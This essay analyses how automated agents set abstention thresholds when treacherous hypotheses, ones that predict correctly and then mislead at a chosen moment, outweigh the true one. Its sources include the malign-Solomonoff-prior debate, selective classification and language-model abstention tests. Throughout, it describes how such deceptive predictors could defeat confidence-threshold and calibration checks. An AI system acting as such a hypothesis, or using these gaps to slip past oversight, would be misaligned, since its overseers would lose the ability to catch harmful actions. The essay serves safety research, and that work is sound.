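# Setting abstention thresholds when adversarially constructed hypotheses dominate the prior

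## Agents that can decline to act, and the threshold problem

An abstention threshold is the level of certainty an automated agent must reach before it acts on its own judgment. The agent might drive a car, prescribe a dose or run commands on a server. In each situation, it works out which action looks right and takes it if its certainty reaches the threshold. Otherwise it abstains, and a helper, usually a person or a trusted system, decides instead. A lower threshold takes less of the helper's time but lets more mistakes through.

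For most uses, a designer can set the certainty threshold by weighing the harm of mistakes against the inconvenience of interruptions. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a harder case, in which new cases may not resemble old ones and a single wrong prediction can cause a catastrophe. The problem is harder still if some of the agent's hypotheses have fitted every observation so far but will mislead it at one particular moment. High certainty may then come mostly from such hypotheses, which makes it unclear what the threshold protects against.

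### Hypotheses, mentors and queries

A hypothesis, in this subject, is a complete model: it gives a probability to every possible next observation, or to every action that a trusted helper might take next. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior, which is a positive weight for each hypothesis, with all the weights summing to one. The weight expresses how plausible the hypothesis is before any data come in. Data turn the prior into a posterior by Bayes' rule:

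posterior weight of h = (prior weight of h × probability h gave to the data) ÷ (the same product, summed over all hypotheses)

The division only rescales the weights so they sum to one again. The agent then predicts by averaging all the hypotheses' predictions, with each prediction weighted by its hypothesis's posterior.

The rule's effect on a wrong hypothesis depends on how wrong it was. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, work through a toy case with about half a million hypotheses about a travel consultant who picks restaurants for three clients. Each hypothesis fixes, for every client and each of four features, whether the consultant asks for that feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Suppose one of the features is a Michelin star, and the consultant once sends a client to a restaurant without one. Every hypothesis that gave the star probability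 1 for that client is eliminated, because its weight is multiplied by the probability it gave the actual choice, which was zero. The hypotheses at 1/3 and 2/3 both keep some weight. The first gave the starless choice probability 2/3 and the second gave it 1/3, so the first doubles its weight relative to the second.

If two hypotheses gave the same probability to everything observed, Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio stays where the prior put it, however long the record is. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) relies on this fact. A hypothesis that copies another until some event and departs from it afterwards keeps its full relative weight until the event occurs.

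The helper is most often called a "mentor" or "demonstrator". In Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, the mentor is a human or a policy already known to be safe, and it selects the action whenever the agent defers to it by making a query. Queries are also the agent's only source of evidence about what the mentor would do, so the agent in the 2021 paper by Cohen and colleagues updates its beliefs about the mentor only from rounds in which the mentor chose. (Cohen and Hutter's agent also holds hypotheses about the world, which it updates every round from its observations and rewards.) Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, restrict feedback to queries for a different reason. In their model, the payoff of a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, which can't be observed directly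 because one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred.

A wrong hypothesis about the mentor loses weight only if it makes a false prediction in a round when the agent asks.

### What abstaining can mean

The simplest way for a model to abstain is to output no prediction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, defines the output of a model that can abstain as either a prediction or an empty symbol. A human expert may take over the case when the model abstains, but the definition does not require it.

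An agent that controls a machine cannot always abstain by staying silent, so the equivalent is a null action, such as stopping the car. A contributor to an online discussion, *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, worries that a cautious agent might choose the null action forever, because any other action is always a bad idea under some of its hypotheses. This worry is justified if the null action brings in no data, since those hypotheses then keep their weight and continue to block other actions.

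Other agents hand over the decision, and their designs also vary. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) separates deferral, where an expert takes the decision, from clarification, where the agent asks a question and keeps control. It proposes that an agent should defer when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior language-model agent keeps a running estimate of the probability that its finished answer will be correct, and either continues or escalates to a senior agent. After escalating, the junior agent takes no further part in the task. The threshold can also apply to expected reward. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the agent yields to a mentor whenever the future reward it expects falls to −1 or lower, on a scale where real rewards lie between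 0 and 1.

In work on misleading hypotheses, an agent that abstains normally asks a mentor to decide instead. The round then goes as well as it would have with the mentor in charge. The agent also gains the mentor's choice as data, which may let it ask less often over time.

### Realizability

Nearly every guarantee in this field assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this assumption realizability and defines it as the prior giving at least some probability to the process that generates the observations. For an agent that models its mentor, realizability means that one hypothesis matches the mentor's actual policy. The prior weight of that true hypothesis is commonly written as δ (delta), and it matters a good deal whether δ is one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

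*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quantifies the assumption by requiring the agent's prior to give every possibility at least 1/k of the probability that a better-informed prior would give it, for some fixed k. If the better-informed prior is certain of the truth, this means δ ≥ 1/k. The talk also says that the real universe will not be among an agent's hypotheses, because the hypotheses have to fit inside the agent. Imitating a mentor is less demanding than modeling a universe, but Cohen and colleagues, who need the assumption for all their results on imitation, also call it infeasible in many realistic contexts.

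Bayesian prediction keeps a guarantee even when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. *Embedded Agency* notes that if each prediction is scored by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened, the agent's total score is never worse than that of any single hypothesis h by more than log(1/prior weight of h). This guarantee covers little, as an example will show.

### Forty misleading hypotheses

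Suppose an agent models its mentor with a prior in three parts. The true hypothesis has weight 0.01. Forty malign hypotheses have weight 0.02 each, for a total of 0.80. A malign hypothesis predicts correctly until a chosen moment, then predicts falsely in a way that would influence the agent's actions. One suggested origin is a short program that simulates a reasoner with its own goals. Ordinary wrong hypotheses, which make mistakes early and without any pattern, have the remaining 0.19. For simplicity, every hypothesis predicts one action per round with certainty, so a single false prediction in a queried round eliminates it.

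During the first rounds the agent asks often, and the ordinary wrong hypotheses drop out. The true hypothesis and the malign ones have all predicted perfectly, so their weights relative to each other do not change. The true hypothesis now has posterior weight 0.01/0.81, about 1.2%, and each malign hypothesis has 0.02/0.81, about 2.5%.

Malign hypotheses need only outweigh the truth, not hold a majority of the prior, so the phrase "dominate the prior", which people sometimes use for this situation, is slightly misleading. Suppose we reduce the malign hypotheses to five, with a combined weight of 0.10, while ordinary wrong hypotheses hold 0.89 and the truth holds 0.01. Nine tenths of the prior is then harmless, but early data remove the ordinary wrong hypotheses, which leaves the malign ones with 0.10/0.11, or 91%, of the remaining weight. In general, if the malign hypotheses have total prior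 weight ε and the truth has prior weight δ, the malign share of what is left is ε/(ε + δ), which exceeds one half whenever ε exceeds δ. In the main example, ε/δ is 80.

The forty can deviate in many patterns, and two extreme ones are enough to bring out the difficulty.

In Case A, all forty deviate in the same round and name the same catastrophic action. Only the true hypothesis names the action the mentor would take. In Case B, each of the forty deviates in a different round, and in every such round the other surviving hypotheses, including the true one, name the right action.

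### A confidence rule meets both cases

The oldest and most natural approach to abstention, which goes back to C. K. Chow's work of 1970, is a confidence rule. The agent acts if the average prediction gives some action at least a set probability, and otherwise it queries.

In Case A, the average prediction gives the catastrophic action a probability of 0.80/0.81, or 98.8%. With a threshold of 95%, the agent carries it out. With a threshold of 99%, it asks the mentor, who picks the right action. That one answer rules out all forty malign hypotheses and raises the probability of the true hypothesis from 1.2% to 100%.

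Case B shows a drawback of the 99% threshold, which otherwise seems the better setting. The agent asks forty times, although the right action already has the most support in the first thirty-nine of those rounds. In the first deviating round, the right action gets 0.79/0.81, or 97.5%, so the agent asks. The answer eliminates one hypothesis and raises the true hypothesis's share from 1/81 to 1/79. In the next round the right action gets 0.77/0.79, slightly less than before, and the agent asks again. The right action's share keeps falling as the total weight shrinks. By the fortieth round only two hypotheses are left, and the malign one has twice the weight of the true one, so the right action has only 33%.

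With a threshold of 95%, the agent would have acted correctly all forty times in Case B without ever asking. But because it never asked, it would not have eliminated any hypotheses, so it would have ended the run as exposed to a Case A round as it was at the start.

| Threshold | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 97.5% | Catastrophe | No queries |
| Between 97.5% and 98.8% | Catastrophe | Forty queries |
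| Above 98.8% | One query, safe | Forty queries |

No value does well in both columns, and the compromise in the middle row has the worst result in each. The agent asks only forty questions because the example has only forty malign hypotheses. If there were four million, each with less prior weight than these but still more than the truth, it would ask four million questions.

The catastrophe in Case A is consistent with the guarantee for Bayesian prediction. Over its whole life, the agent can score worse than the true hypothesis by up to log₂(1/0.01), about 6.6 bits, and the guarantee does not limit how much of that loss can occur in a single round. In Case A, removing the ordinary wrong hypotheses accounts for 0.3 bits. The remaining 6.3 bits are the penalty for giving the right action a probability of 1/81 in the one round that mattered.

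Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave what is probably the clearest explanation of why no threshold works in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the 2021 imitation paper. He imagined N hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions. In one decision, nobody knows which, all the bad hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction. In each of the others, a single bad hypothesis disagrees with the right action. All N decisions look the same to the agent, because in each one a single hypothesis disagrees with all the rest. The agent can't tell whether that hypothesis is correct or malign without asking, so Christiano concluded that it has to ask all N times.

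In the forty-hypothesis example, the truth stands out even less, since it has half the weight of any malign hypothesis. A threshold strict enough to trigger a query when only the truth dissents will also trigger one whenever any malign hypothesis dissents. In general, safety in Case A needs a threshold above 1 − δ/(ε + δ), while avoiding the queries in Case B needs one no higher than 1 − w/(ε + δ), where w is the total weight of the hypotheses that dissent in a given round. Both are possible only if w is smaller than δ. With 160 malign hypotheses of weight 0.005 each, deviating one at a time, a threshold of 99% would succeed in both cases. If they deviate in pairs, each pair weighs as much as the truth, and no threshold satisfies both conditions. A designer who hopes to satisfy both therefore has to know δ rather well and something about when the malign hypotheses err.

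Case B may be unrealistic. Michael Cohen, replying to Christiano, called the spacing "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world, arguing that most wrong models would err early and in large groups, so each answer would remove a good fraction of them. That fairly describes the 0.19 in the example. Christiano answered that this convenient phase has to end if there are any treacherous hypotheses, since those do not err early. Cohen had already acknowledged the tension in an earlier design of his own. More pessimism makes that agent safer, but also makes it need more observations before it starts to act. In a post with the same title as its paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, he wrote that he did not know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism high enough to trust.

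## Why misleading hypotheses might outweigh the true one

In the example, the forty malign hypotheses outweigh the true one eighty to one only by assumption. Theorists disagree about whether a sensible prior could weight the hypotheses this way. They mostly debate the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, which many of them regard as the ideal that practical learning methods approximate.

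### A prior over all programs

In the Solomonoff prior, every hypothesis is a computer program that prints a sequence of observations, and a program of L bits has a weight of about 2^−L. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* treats this weight as the probability of sampling the hypothesis by tossing a coin for each bit of the program. To predict what follows 0101, one compares the total weight of all programs that print 01010 with the total weight of all programs that print 01011.

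Realizability holds automatically for any world that a computer could simulate, because the set contains a program for that world. If the shortest such program has L bits, then δ is about 2^−L.

The prior has two well-known defects. No computer can calculate it exactly, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), illustrates the second defect with an invented language, python^10, in which the programmer must type every character outside quotation marks ten times. The shortest way to write almost anything in python^10 is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and tell the computer to execute it. Defenders of the prior usually answer that computable approximations exist, and that versions of the prior based on different languages converge as data accumulate. Sven Neth, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022),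 argues that these two answers are in tension.

Xu also uses python^10 to illustrate that the shortest program for a task may run another system inside itself, in which case it inherits that system's flaws. If python^10 were secure and Python were not, nearly all the shortest python^10 programs would be insecure.

### Civilizations inside short programs

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the system inside the shortest program might be a civilization with its own goals. His argument has four premises:

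1. Some very short programs contain reasoning agents.
2. Some of those agents would want to influence whoever uses the prior.
3. They could do so by predicting well and then lying at a moment of their choice.
4. Their programs could be shorter than the honest one, because the agents can work out which observations matter to someone.

For the first premise, Xu estimates the length of a program in bytes. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbors are on, and enthusiasts have written it in as few as six bytes. Xu adds eight bytes for a starting pattern that would lead to intelligent life and two for a rule that reads out one cell at regular intervals, for a total of about 16. The eight bytes are a guess, so Xu gives a final range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

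A 16-byte program has a weight of only 2^−128, but Xu points out that the programs competing with it are far longer. He estimates that by the time anyone uses the prior for an important decision, the data will contain at least a megabyte of information, and every program that still fits will be about a million bytes long. Even if a program uses a thousand bytes to describe a universe with inhabitants, that is only a tenth of a percent of its length.

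Xu argues that a program can predict correctly for a while and then mislead without containing an explicit switch. The program contains only some physics and a starting state, and the inhabitants of the world it simulates decide to predict well now and lie later. This is a reply to the objection that a program that changes its behavior would seem to need extra bits to encode the switch, making it strictly longer than the same program without one.

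*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor without goals called Scientist AI, develops the objection further. Scientist AI's hypotheses are networks of causes and effects, and they argue that a hidden agenda would make a hypothesis less probable in two ways. First, writing an agent into the network takes extra bits, and ten extra bits cut the prior by a factor of 1,024. Second, the neural network that works out each hypothesis's predictions never has enough computation, so using some of it to plan a takeover makes other predictions worse, and the hypothesis fits the data less well. They add that the threat needs more research.

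Xu's reply weakens the first penalty, which assumes that someone has to write the agent in. It weakens the second less, because a program that must simulate a universe before it can predict anything has no real chance when computing power is limited. Still, both penalties are relative to the best honest hypothesis, which may itself be long and slow.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Cohen, takes a different approach. It argues that if an explanation involving a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, people could find it by asking the system for its explanations. The system would also predict the harm that such an agent does, so a safety check on predicted harm would make it withhold its answer. This works for a hypothesis that describes a malicious agent truthfully. The forty malign hypotheses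 in the example are different because they predict that the mentor would choose the catastrophic action. The paper also assumes a neutral prior and sets aside the case in which someone has engineered the prior to do harm.

### Whether the agents would try, and whether they could

According to Xu, agents who found that their physics was very simple would realize that their behavior already affects the prior's predictions. For example, the prior includes a program that simulates our universe and, from 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon. We could control that program's predictions by moving iron. If someone in another universe relied on those predictions, we could partly control that person's decisions.

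The attempt might require few resources. In 2021, in the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano retold his argument as a story in which the civilization makes the attempt with a probability of only 1%. The corresponding hypothesis loses about 7 bits, since 1/100 is roughly 2^−7, and in the other 99% of cases the civilization uses no resources on it.

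Xu considers two reasons why agents might not try to influence the prior. The first is that working out who uses the prior, and for what, could take enormous computing power that they would rather use for other things. He answers that the computation needed is roughly fixed while the number of universes to influence is large, though he grants that it could be too much if success required simulating another world's history in exact detail. The second is that civilizations with opposite aims might cancel one another out. But a hypothesis's weight falls so steeply with its length that the simplest civilization may dominate any given version of the prior, and rivals of equal weight could draw lots to take turns.

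Cohen made a more basic objection. The inhabitants of a program never see its output, so they cannot know which of their actions affects it. He imagined a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing. The inhabitants would face 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Being more intelligent would not help them, because nothing inside their world is evidence about the output.

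Christiano answered that the honest program has the same difficulty, because reading the data from one particular camera on Earth also takes a long and arbitrary piece of extra machinery. He thought that, of the output rules that would produce something coherent, far more would pick up a signal that a civilization had made conspicuous, such as a pattern of star-sized clumps of matter, than would pick up that camera. The civilization can also write to many possible channels at once and ignore the ones it can't control. Comparing the agents with the camera seems logically right to me, but the size of the advantage rests on Christiano's intuition, and neither of them counted the output rules.

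The third premise requires the agents to predict well, and *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, questions whether they could. Agents inside a computable program cannot compute the universal prior, so they cannot simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can simulate people who use a practical substitute. But such a substitute would favor fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe, irrelevant galaxies included, is very slow. The agents could therefore influence only the universal prior, which they can't reason about.

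A commenter replied that approximate understanding is enough, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signs of trustworthiness the officials look for, and exploit them, without building a copy of the government. Nostalgebraist answered that a small error in an approximation can have a large effect. In fluid dynamics, for example, a model that leaves out the thin layer of slow air next to a wing gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. Whether the malign-prior argument fails in the same way remains open.

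The guarantee for Bayesian prediction is a more general defense, but it is too loose to rule out a single deliberate false prediction. In a computable world, the predictor's total loss can exceed that of the true hypothesis by at most L bits, where L is the length of the true program, so agents that keep making false predictions must eventually lose their influence. If malign hypotheses outweigh the truth by a factor of 2^100 and all make a false prediction in the same round, the predictor loses about 100 bits in that round. A true program one megabyte long allows an excess loss of 8 million bits. Ordinary learning will use up most of that, but the false prediction needs only about 100 bits.

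The guarantee also assumes that the world does not depend on the predictor's output. If people act on the predictions, the world contains the predictor, which is uncomputable, so no program in the set describes that world exactly. In the extreme case, someone could copy the predictor and always bring about whichever outcome it gave the lower probability. This is less of a problem for an agent that only imitates a mentor because, as Cohen noted in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the imitator can be bigger than the mentor it models. A false prediction can still mislead the imitator in a round where the correction comes too late.

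### The cost of pointing at the right observations

The first three premises would give malign hypotheses some weight. To give them more weight than the truth, Christiano needs the fourth.

The true program for a camera's data must specify the laws of physics, where in the universe the camera is, and how to turn the camera's state into bits. The last two instructions, known as bridge rules, can be long because data might come from a great many places in a universe. A civilization that wants influence can save some of that length by looking for places where someone is using the prior to make an important decision, then transmitting the data that a person there would see.

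The agents can ignore every universe whose version of the prior does not favor them, which by Xu's rough estimate leaves one in a million to one in a billion. They can also ignore unimportant decisions, which Xu estimates leaves perhaps one in a thousand. Together, these factors multiply the agents' weight by 10^9 to 10^12, a saving of 30 to 40 bits.

The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, in a review beneath Xu's post, argued that the problem extends beyond the Solomonoff prior. She described a highly intelligent being that wakes up in a strange world, works out its laws, and still wonders why it is itself and not some other person or thing. The hypothesis that it lives in a simulation answers the question, because simulators would have a reason to choose its point of view. On her account, an agent is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its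 own observations, and can reason well enough about what other civilizations would do.

The Solomonoff prior has a flaw that favors malign hypotheses. We know that anything reasoning about our universe is a physical part of it, so we expect its data to come from sensors attached to a computer or a brain. The prior doesn't include this expectation, so an honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that the data comes from such sensors and not from, say, the inside of a star. A malign hypothesis needs fewer of those bits. Cole Wyeth explained in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that this is why he partly gave up his earlier view, which was that if a correct prior gives simulators serious weight, we should too, and there is no attack to worry about.

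Wyeth also quotes an accounting by Wei Dai, who compared a real planet with simulations of it run by another civilization. Suppose both universes have the same physics. The two descriptions are then:

real planet = physics + starting conditions + pointer to the planet

simulated planet = physics + the simulators' starting conditions + pointer to the simulation

If the second and third terms are about equal in length, each simulation weighs as much as the real planet, and a trillion simulations run by one civilization together outweigh the planet a trillion to one. It takes about 40 bits to pick one item out of a trillion, so this advantage disappears if the pointer to a simulation is 40 bits longer than the pointer to the planet.

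Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. For it to be malign, the simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have spare computing power, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. The requirement of an early start is compatible with Xu's remark that large numbers take few bits to specify. A round number such as 10^100 takes only a few symbols, but pointing to a particular late moment may require a typical hundred-digit number, which takes about 330 bits.

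### How large the ratio might be

In the forty-hypothesis example, the malign-to-true ratio, ε/δ, is only about 2^6.3, an advantage of 6.3 bits. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of at least 2^100 (about 10^30). He reasoned that models might be a trillion bits long, and he saw no reason to expect the lengths of the best honest model and the best treacherous one to match to within 100 bits, or one part in ten billion.

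With a ratio of 2^100, the confidence rule from the previous section would need a threshold with thirty nines after the decimal point to be safe when all the malign hypotheses mislead the agent at once. Kosoy warned in her exchange under Xu's post that an agent that strict would always pause.

Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter than the treacherous one. A treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be simpler on its own than the whole model.

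Christiano replied, "Subroutines of functions aren't always simpler." A program that calculates the first trillion digits of pi is short, although the digits would fill a very large file. Similarly, if the truth is a detailed simulation of a human mentor, the shortest program might be one that derives the simulation from something more compact. Cohen could respond that whatever reasoning compresses the mentor can be extracted and used as an honest model. Christiano considered whether this always works the central question. If it did, he said, one could use the shortest model and would not need queries. Cohen agreed that his main view was that it does, and said he worked on the problem in case that view was wrong.

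I find no measurement in this exchange that would settle it.

 

The disagreement has large consequences because a malign hypothesis much shorter than the truth has many variants that are also shorter than the truth. Cohen pointed out that a single malign hypothesis with n times the weight of the truth still takes only one query to expose. Christiano replied that if a treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there should be around 2^100 treacherous models shorter than the honest one, because adding spare bits to the treacherous model produces new ones. These variants all mispredict in the same round if the spare bits are junk (Case A), but they can mispredict in different rounds if the bits set when the model betrays (Case B).

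Kosoy at first thought that a very high ratio would undermine the worry itself. If the laws of physics became much shorter when described as part of a malign simulation, that would be strong evidence that we live in one, and AI risk would be a minor concern by comparison. Christiano objected that the shortest good predictor to run on a computer might well reason about which parts of reality matter, even if reality itself doesn't work that way. Kosoy withdrew the claim. The simulation hypothesis can save a great many bits on the bridge rules without shortening the laws of physics, because it explains why the AI is in a position worth attacking.

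### Attempts to repair the prior

If the bridge rules are the source of the advantage, one remedy is to make them cheap for everyone. Kosoy proposed a prior that combines a preference for short descriptions with a preference for easy computations. It generates a hypothesis in four steps:

1. Draw a program from the Solomonoff prior, to play the part of physics.
2. Draw a number n from a distribution with a very large average.
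3. Build a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, that has n states and random transitions between them.
4. Feed the program's output through the automaton, which plays the part of the bridge rules.

Bridge rules may now be long, as long as they are easy to compute, so a malign hypothesis gains little by shortening them.

Christiano had considered something similar and found a problem with giant universes that perform every possible computation. The "physics" of such a universe is very short, which leaves the bridge rules to select one computation. Kosoy replied that this selection is very improbable in her version. To pick out a program of n bits, the automaton needs about n particular states with the right transitions. If it has m states, the chance that a random automaton contains them is about m^−n. For n = 100 and m = 1,000 that is 10^−300, whereas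 the Solomonoff prior would give the same program a probability of 2^−100, or about 10^−30.

Another remedy is to penalize running time. The speed prior, which Xu discusses, penalizes a program by roughly the logarithm of its running time, so a program that must run for 10^60 steps loses about 200 bits. This heavily penalizes programs that simulate civilizations which have to evolve before they can predict anything. It also penalizes benign hypotheses that simulate a universe, though an agent that only models a mentor may not need those. Xu reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that fast programs can be malign too, because the quickest way to solve a problem may be to search for a solution, and the search may turn up something with goals.

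A commenter on Wyeth's post prefers a hard limit on the length and running time of the programs considered. This version is computable and keeps a bound on total error. Another commenter replied that such a bound does not rule out a predictor with goals, which can wait any length of time before making a false prediction that serves those goals.

Xu also suggests choosing the version of the prior at random, for instance by letting precise historical data determine the programming language. Agents who could not predict the language would be unable to concentrate on the universes that favor them, and would lose the 20 to 30 bits that Xu estimates they gain by doing so. The defense fails if some civilizations can simulate the history with little compute, or if many of them coordinate across all the possible languages.

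Christiano found the idea of writing down the right prior somewhat frightening, since an attacker needs only one gap that the designer has missed. Kosoy was more hopeful. She argued that attackers who evolved in universes that suit a biased prior would tend to share its bias, so most errors should raise or lower ε and δ together. Christiano conceded that a repair need not be perfect, as long as it brings ε/δ down to a manageable size. That size depends on how many questions the mentor will answer, because in the worst case the number of queries grows in proportion to the ratio.

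## Thresholds on confidence: selective prediction

The 95% and 99% thresholds in the forty-hypothesis example were arbitrary. A designer can instead derive a threshold from how much harm mistakes and interruptions do. Statisticians have studied such rules since the 1950s, under the names "classification with a reject option" and "selective prediction".

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong action costs L, abstaining costs c, and a right action costs nothing. If the agent's preferred action is right with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, while abstaining costs c whatever the truth is. Acting is cheaper when

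(1 − p)L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L.

This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If an error is five times as bad as abstaining, the threshold is 0.8. The agent does not need an exact probability to apply the rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

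Small differences in confidence matter when errors are catastrophic. If L is 1,000,000c, the threshold is 0.999999. An agent that is 99.99% sure of its action should still abstain, because acting has an expected loss of 100c.

Few agents could ever reach such a threshold by experience. If an agent starts out considering every error rate for itself equally likely and then predicts its mentor correctly n times in a row, Bayes' rule gives it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being right the next time. It would need about a million correct predictions in a row before it could act once without asking. If the mentor sometimes chose at random between two equally good actions, the agent would stay below the threshold in those situations forever.

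Halting constantly is correct if every error really is that harmful. Most errors are not, and the general form of the rule accounts for this by comparing each action's expected loss with c. A robot could then move a cup at 90% certainty and still ask before it touches the gas supply. But this requires an estimate of the harm each action might do, and an agent that only imitates its mentor has no such estimate.

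A designer who cannot assign a loss to abstaining can instead fix an acceptable error rate and let the agent act as often as that allows, or fix how often the agent must act and minimize its errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both options lead to the same kind of strategy as assigning a loss does. Under that strategy, the agent acts when the expected loss is below a cut-off, abstains when it is above, and if necessary tosses a weighted coin when it is exactly equal.

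### Risk, coverage and the price of zero error

An abstaining agent's performance has two measures: coverage, the share of cases in which it acts, and risk, its average loss in those cases. The risk–coverage curve shows the highest coverage achievable at each level of risk.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, worked out how much coverage remains if the risk must be zero. They assumed realizability, labels without noise, and cases drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Under these assumptions, the best strategy is to act only when all hypotheses that fit the data agree. Any bolder strategy sometimes acts when two such hypotheses disagree, and either might be the true one. El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that this differs from the common practice of setting a threshold on a confidence score. Average confidence can be high even when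 the correct hypothesis gives a different answer.

For a finite set of N hypotheses and m labeled cases, they proved that the coverage is at least

1 − (0.69N + ln(1/q))/m

with probability 1 − q. Suppose the set consisted only of the true hypothesis and the forty malign ones, and the agent faced yes-or-no decisions. After 1,000 labeled cases, the agent could act on at least 96.9% of new cases, with 95% probability, and never make an error. If it had to act on every case, their bound for full coverage would limit its error rate to about 0.74%. Prior weights appear in neither calculation, so it makes no difference that the malign hypotheses outweigh the truth eighty to one.

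The coverage result depends on the distribution staying fixed. If it does, the 1,000 cases will probably rule out a malign hypothesis that often departs from the truth, and one that rarely departs from it will rarely cause an abstention. This reasoning fails for a hypothesis that first departs from the truth on a particular date, because no earlier case has that date. The agent would still make no errors, since a unanimous answer from hypotheses that include the true one is correct under any distribution. But it could abstain in far more than 3.1% of later rounds.

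The upper bound on the abstention rate also grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses, N. With four million hypotheses, the agent would need more than 90 million labeled cases to guarantee 97% coverage.

With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage may be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the cases are points on two arcs in a plane, and each hypothesis is a straight line that separates "yes" from "no". The hypotheses that fit the data agree only inside the polygons formed by joining the labeled points on each arc. Each polygon touches its arc only at the labeled points, so a new point almost surely falls outside the region of agreement, and the agent must abstain however many labeled points it has.

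Results are better for less awkward distributions. For example, linear classifiers allow useful coverage with zero error if the points come from a mixture of Gaussians. A later paper, *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011), drops the assumption that some hypothesis is perfect. Under a condition on how the errors are distributed, its learner matches the best hypothesis in the set wherever it answers, and it abstains on a smaller region as data accumulate. Computing the exact strategy is usually impractical, so Wiener and El-Yaniv approximate it.

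### Stated thresholds in language models

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The loss from abstaining, c, then equals the loss from an error, L, so Chow's threshold is zero. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by always guessing.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep producing confident falsehoods because the main tests penalize admitting uncertainty as much as an error. They asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They predict many such errors before any tuning. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. They propose changing how the tests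 are scored so that errors are penalized more than admitting uncertainty.

One way to do this is to state Chow's threshold in the question. In a version that Kalai and others proposed in 2026, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so a model should answer only if its probability of being right exceeds t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that Kalai and others found that four frontier models abstained more often as t rose. But at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four would have scored higher by always abstaining.

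Moon tested the same rule on twelve versions of small open models, using 1,000 short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Moon also told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored 0.037.

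Inviting these small models to abstain changed their behavior, but the threshold itself had almost no effect. Their training may explain this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method that taught a single model to behave differently at different stated thresholds.

AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and others, uses questions that have no answer. Like the work on stated thresholds, it concerns ordinary ignorance, where the model lacks a fact or the question lacks an answer. Neither tests a predictor that is reliable until an error would do the most harm.

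### Why accurate confidence is not enough

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right in 90% of the rounds where it is 90% confident. Calibration alone may not make Chow's rule safe for an agent with malign hypotheses in its prior.

In Case A, where the malign hypotheses all deviate together, the agent gives the catastrophic action a probability of 98.8%. This number would be accurate if the true hypothesis were drawn at random according to the agent's weights. But weights based on program length, as in the Solomonoff prior, need not match how often such hypotheses are true.

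Checking the agent's record does not reveal the problem. Until the first betrayal, the surviving hypotheses all agree, so the agent is fully confident, always right, and passes any calibration test. An agent that used the true hypothesis, or a prior with no malign hypotheses, would have the same record.

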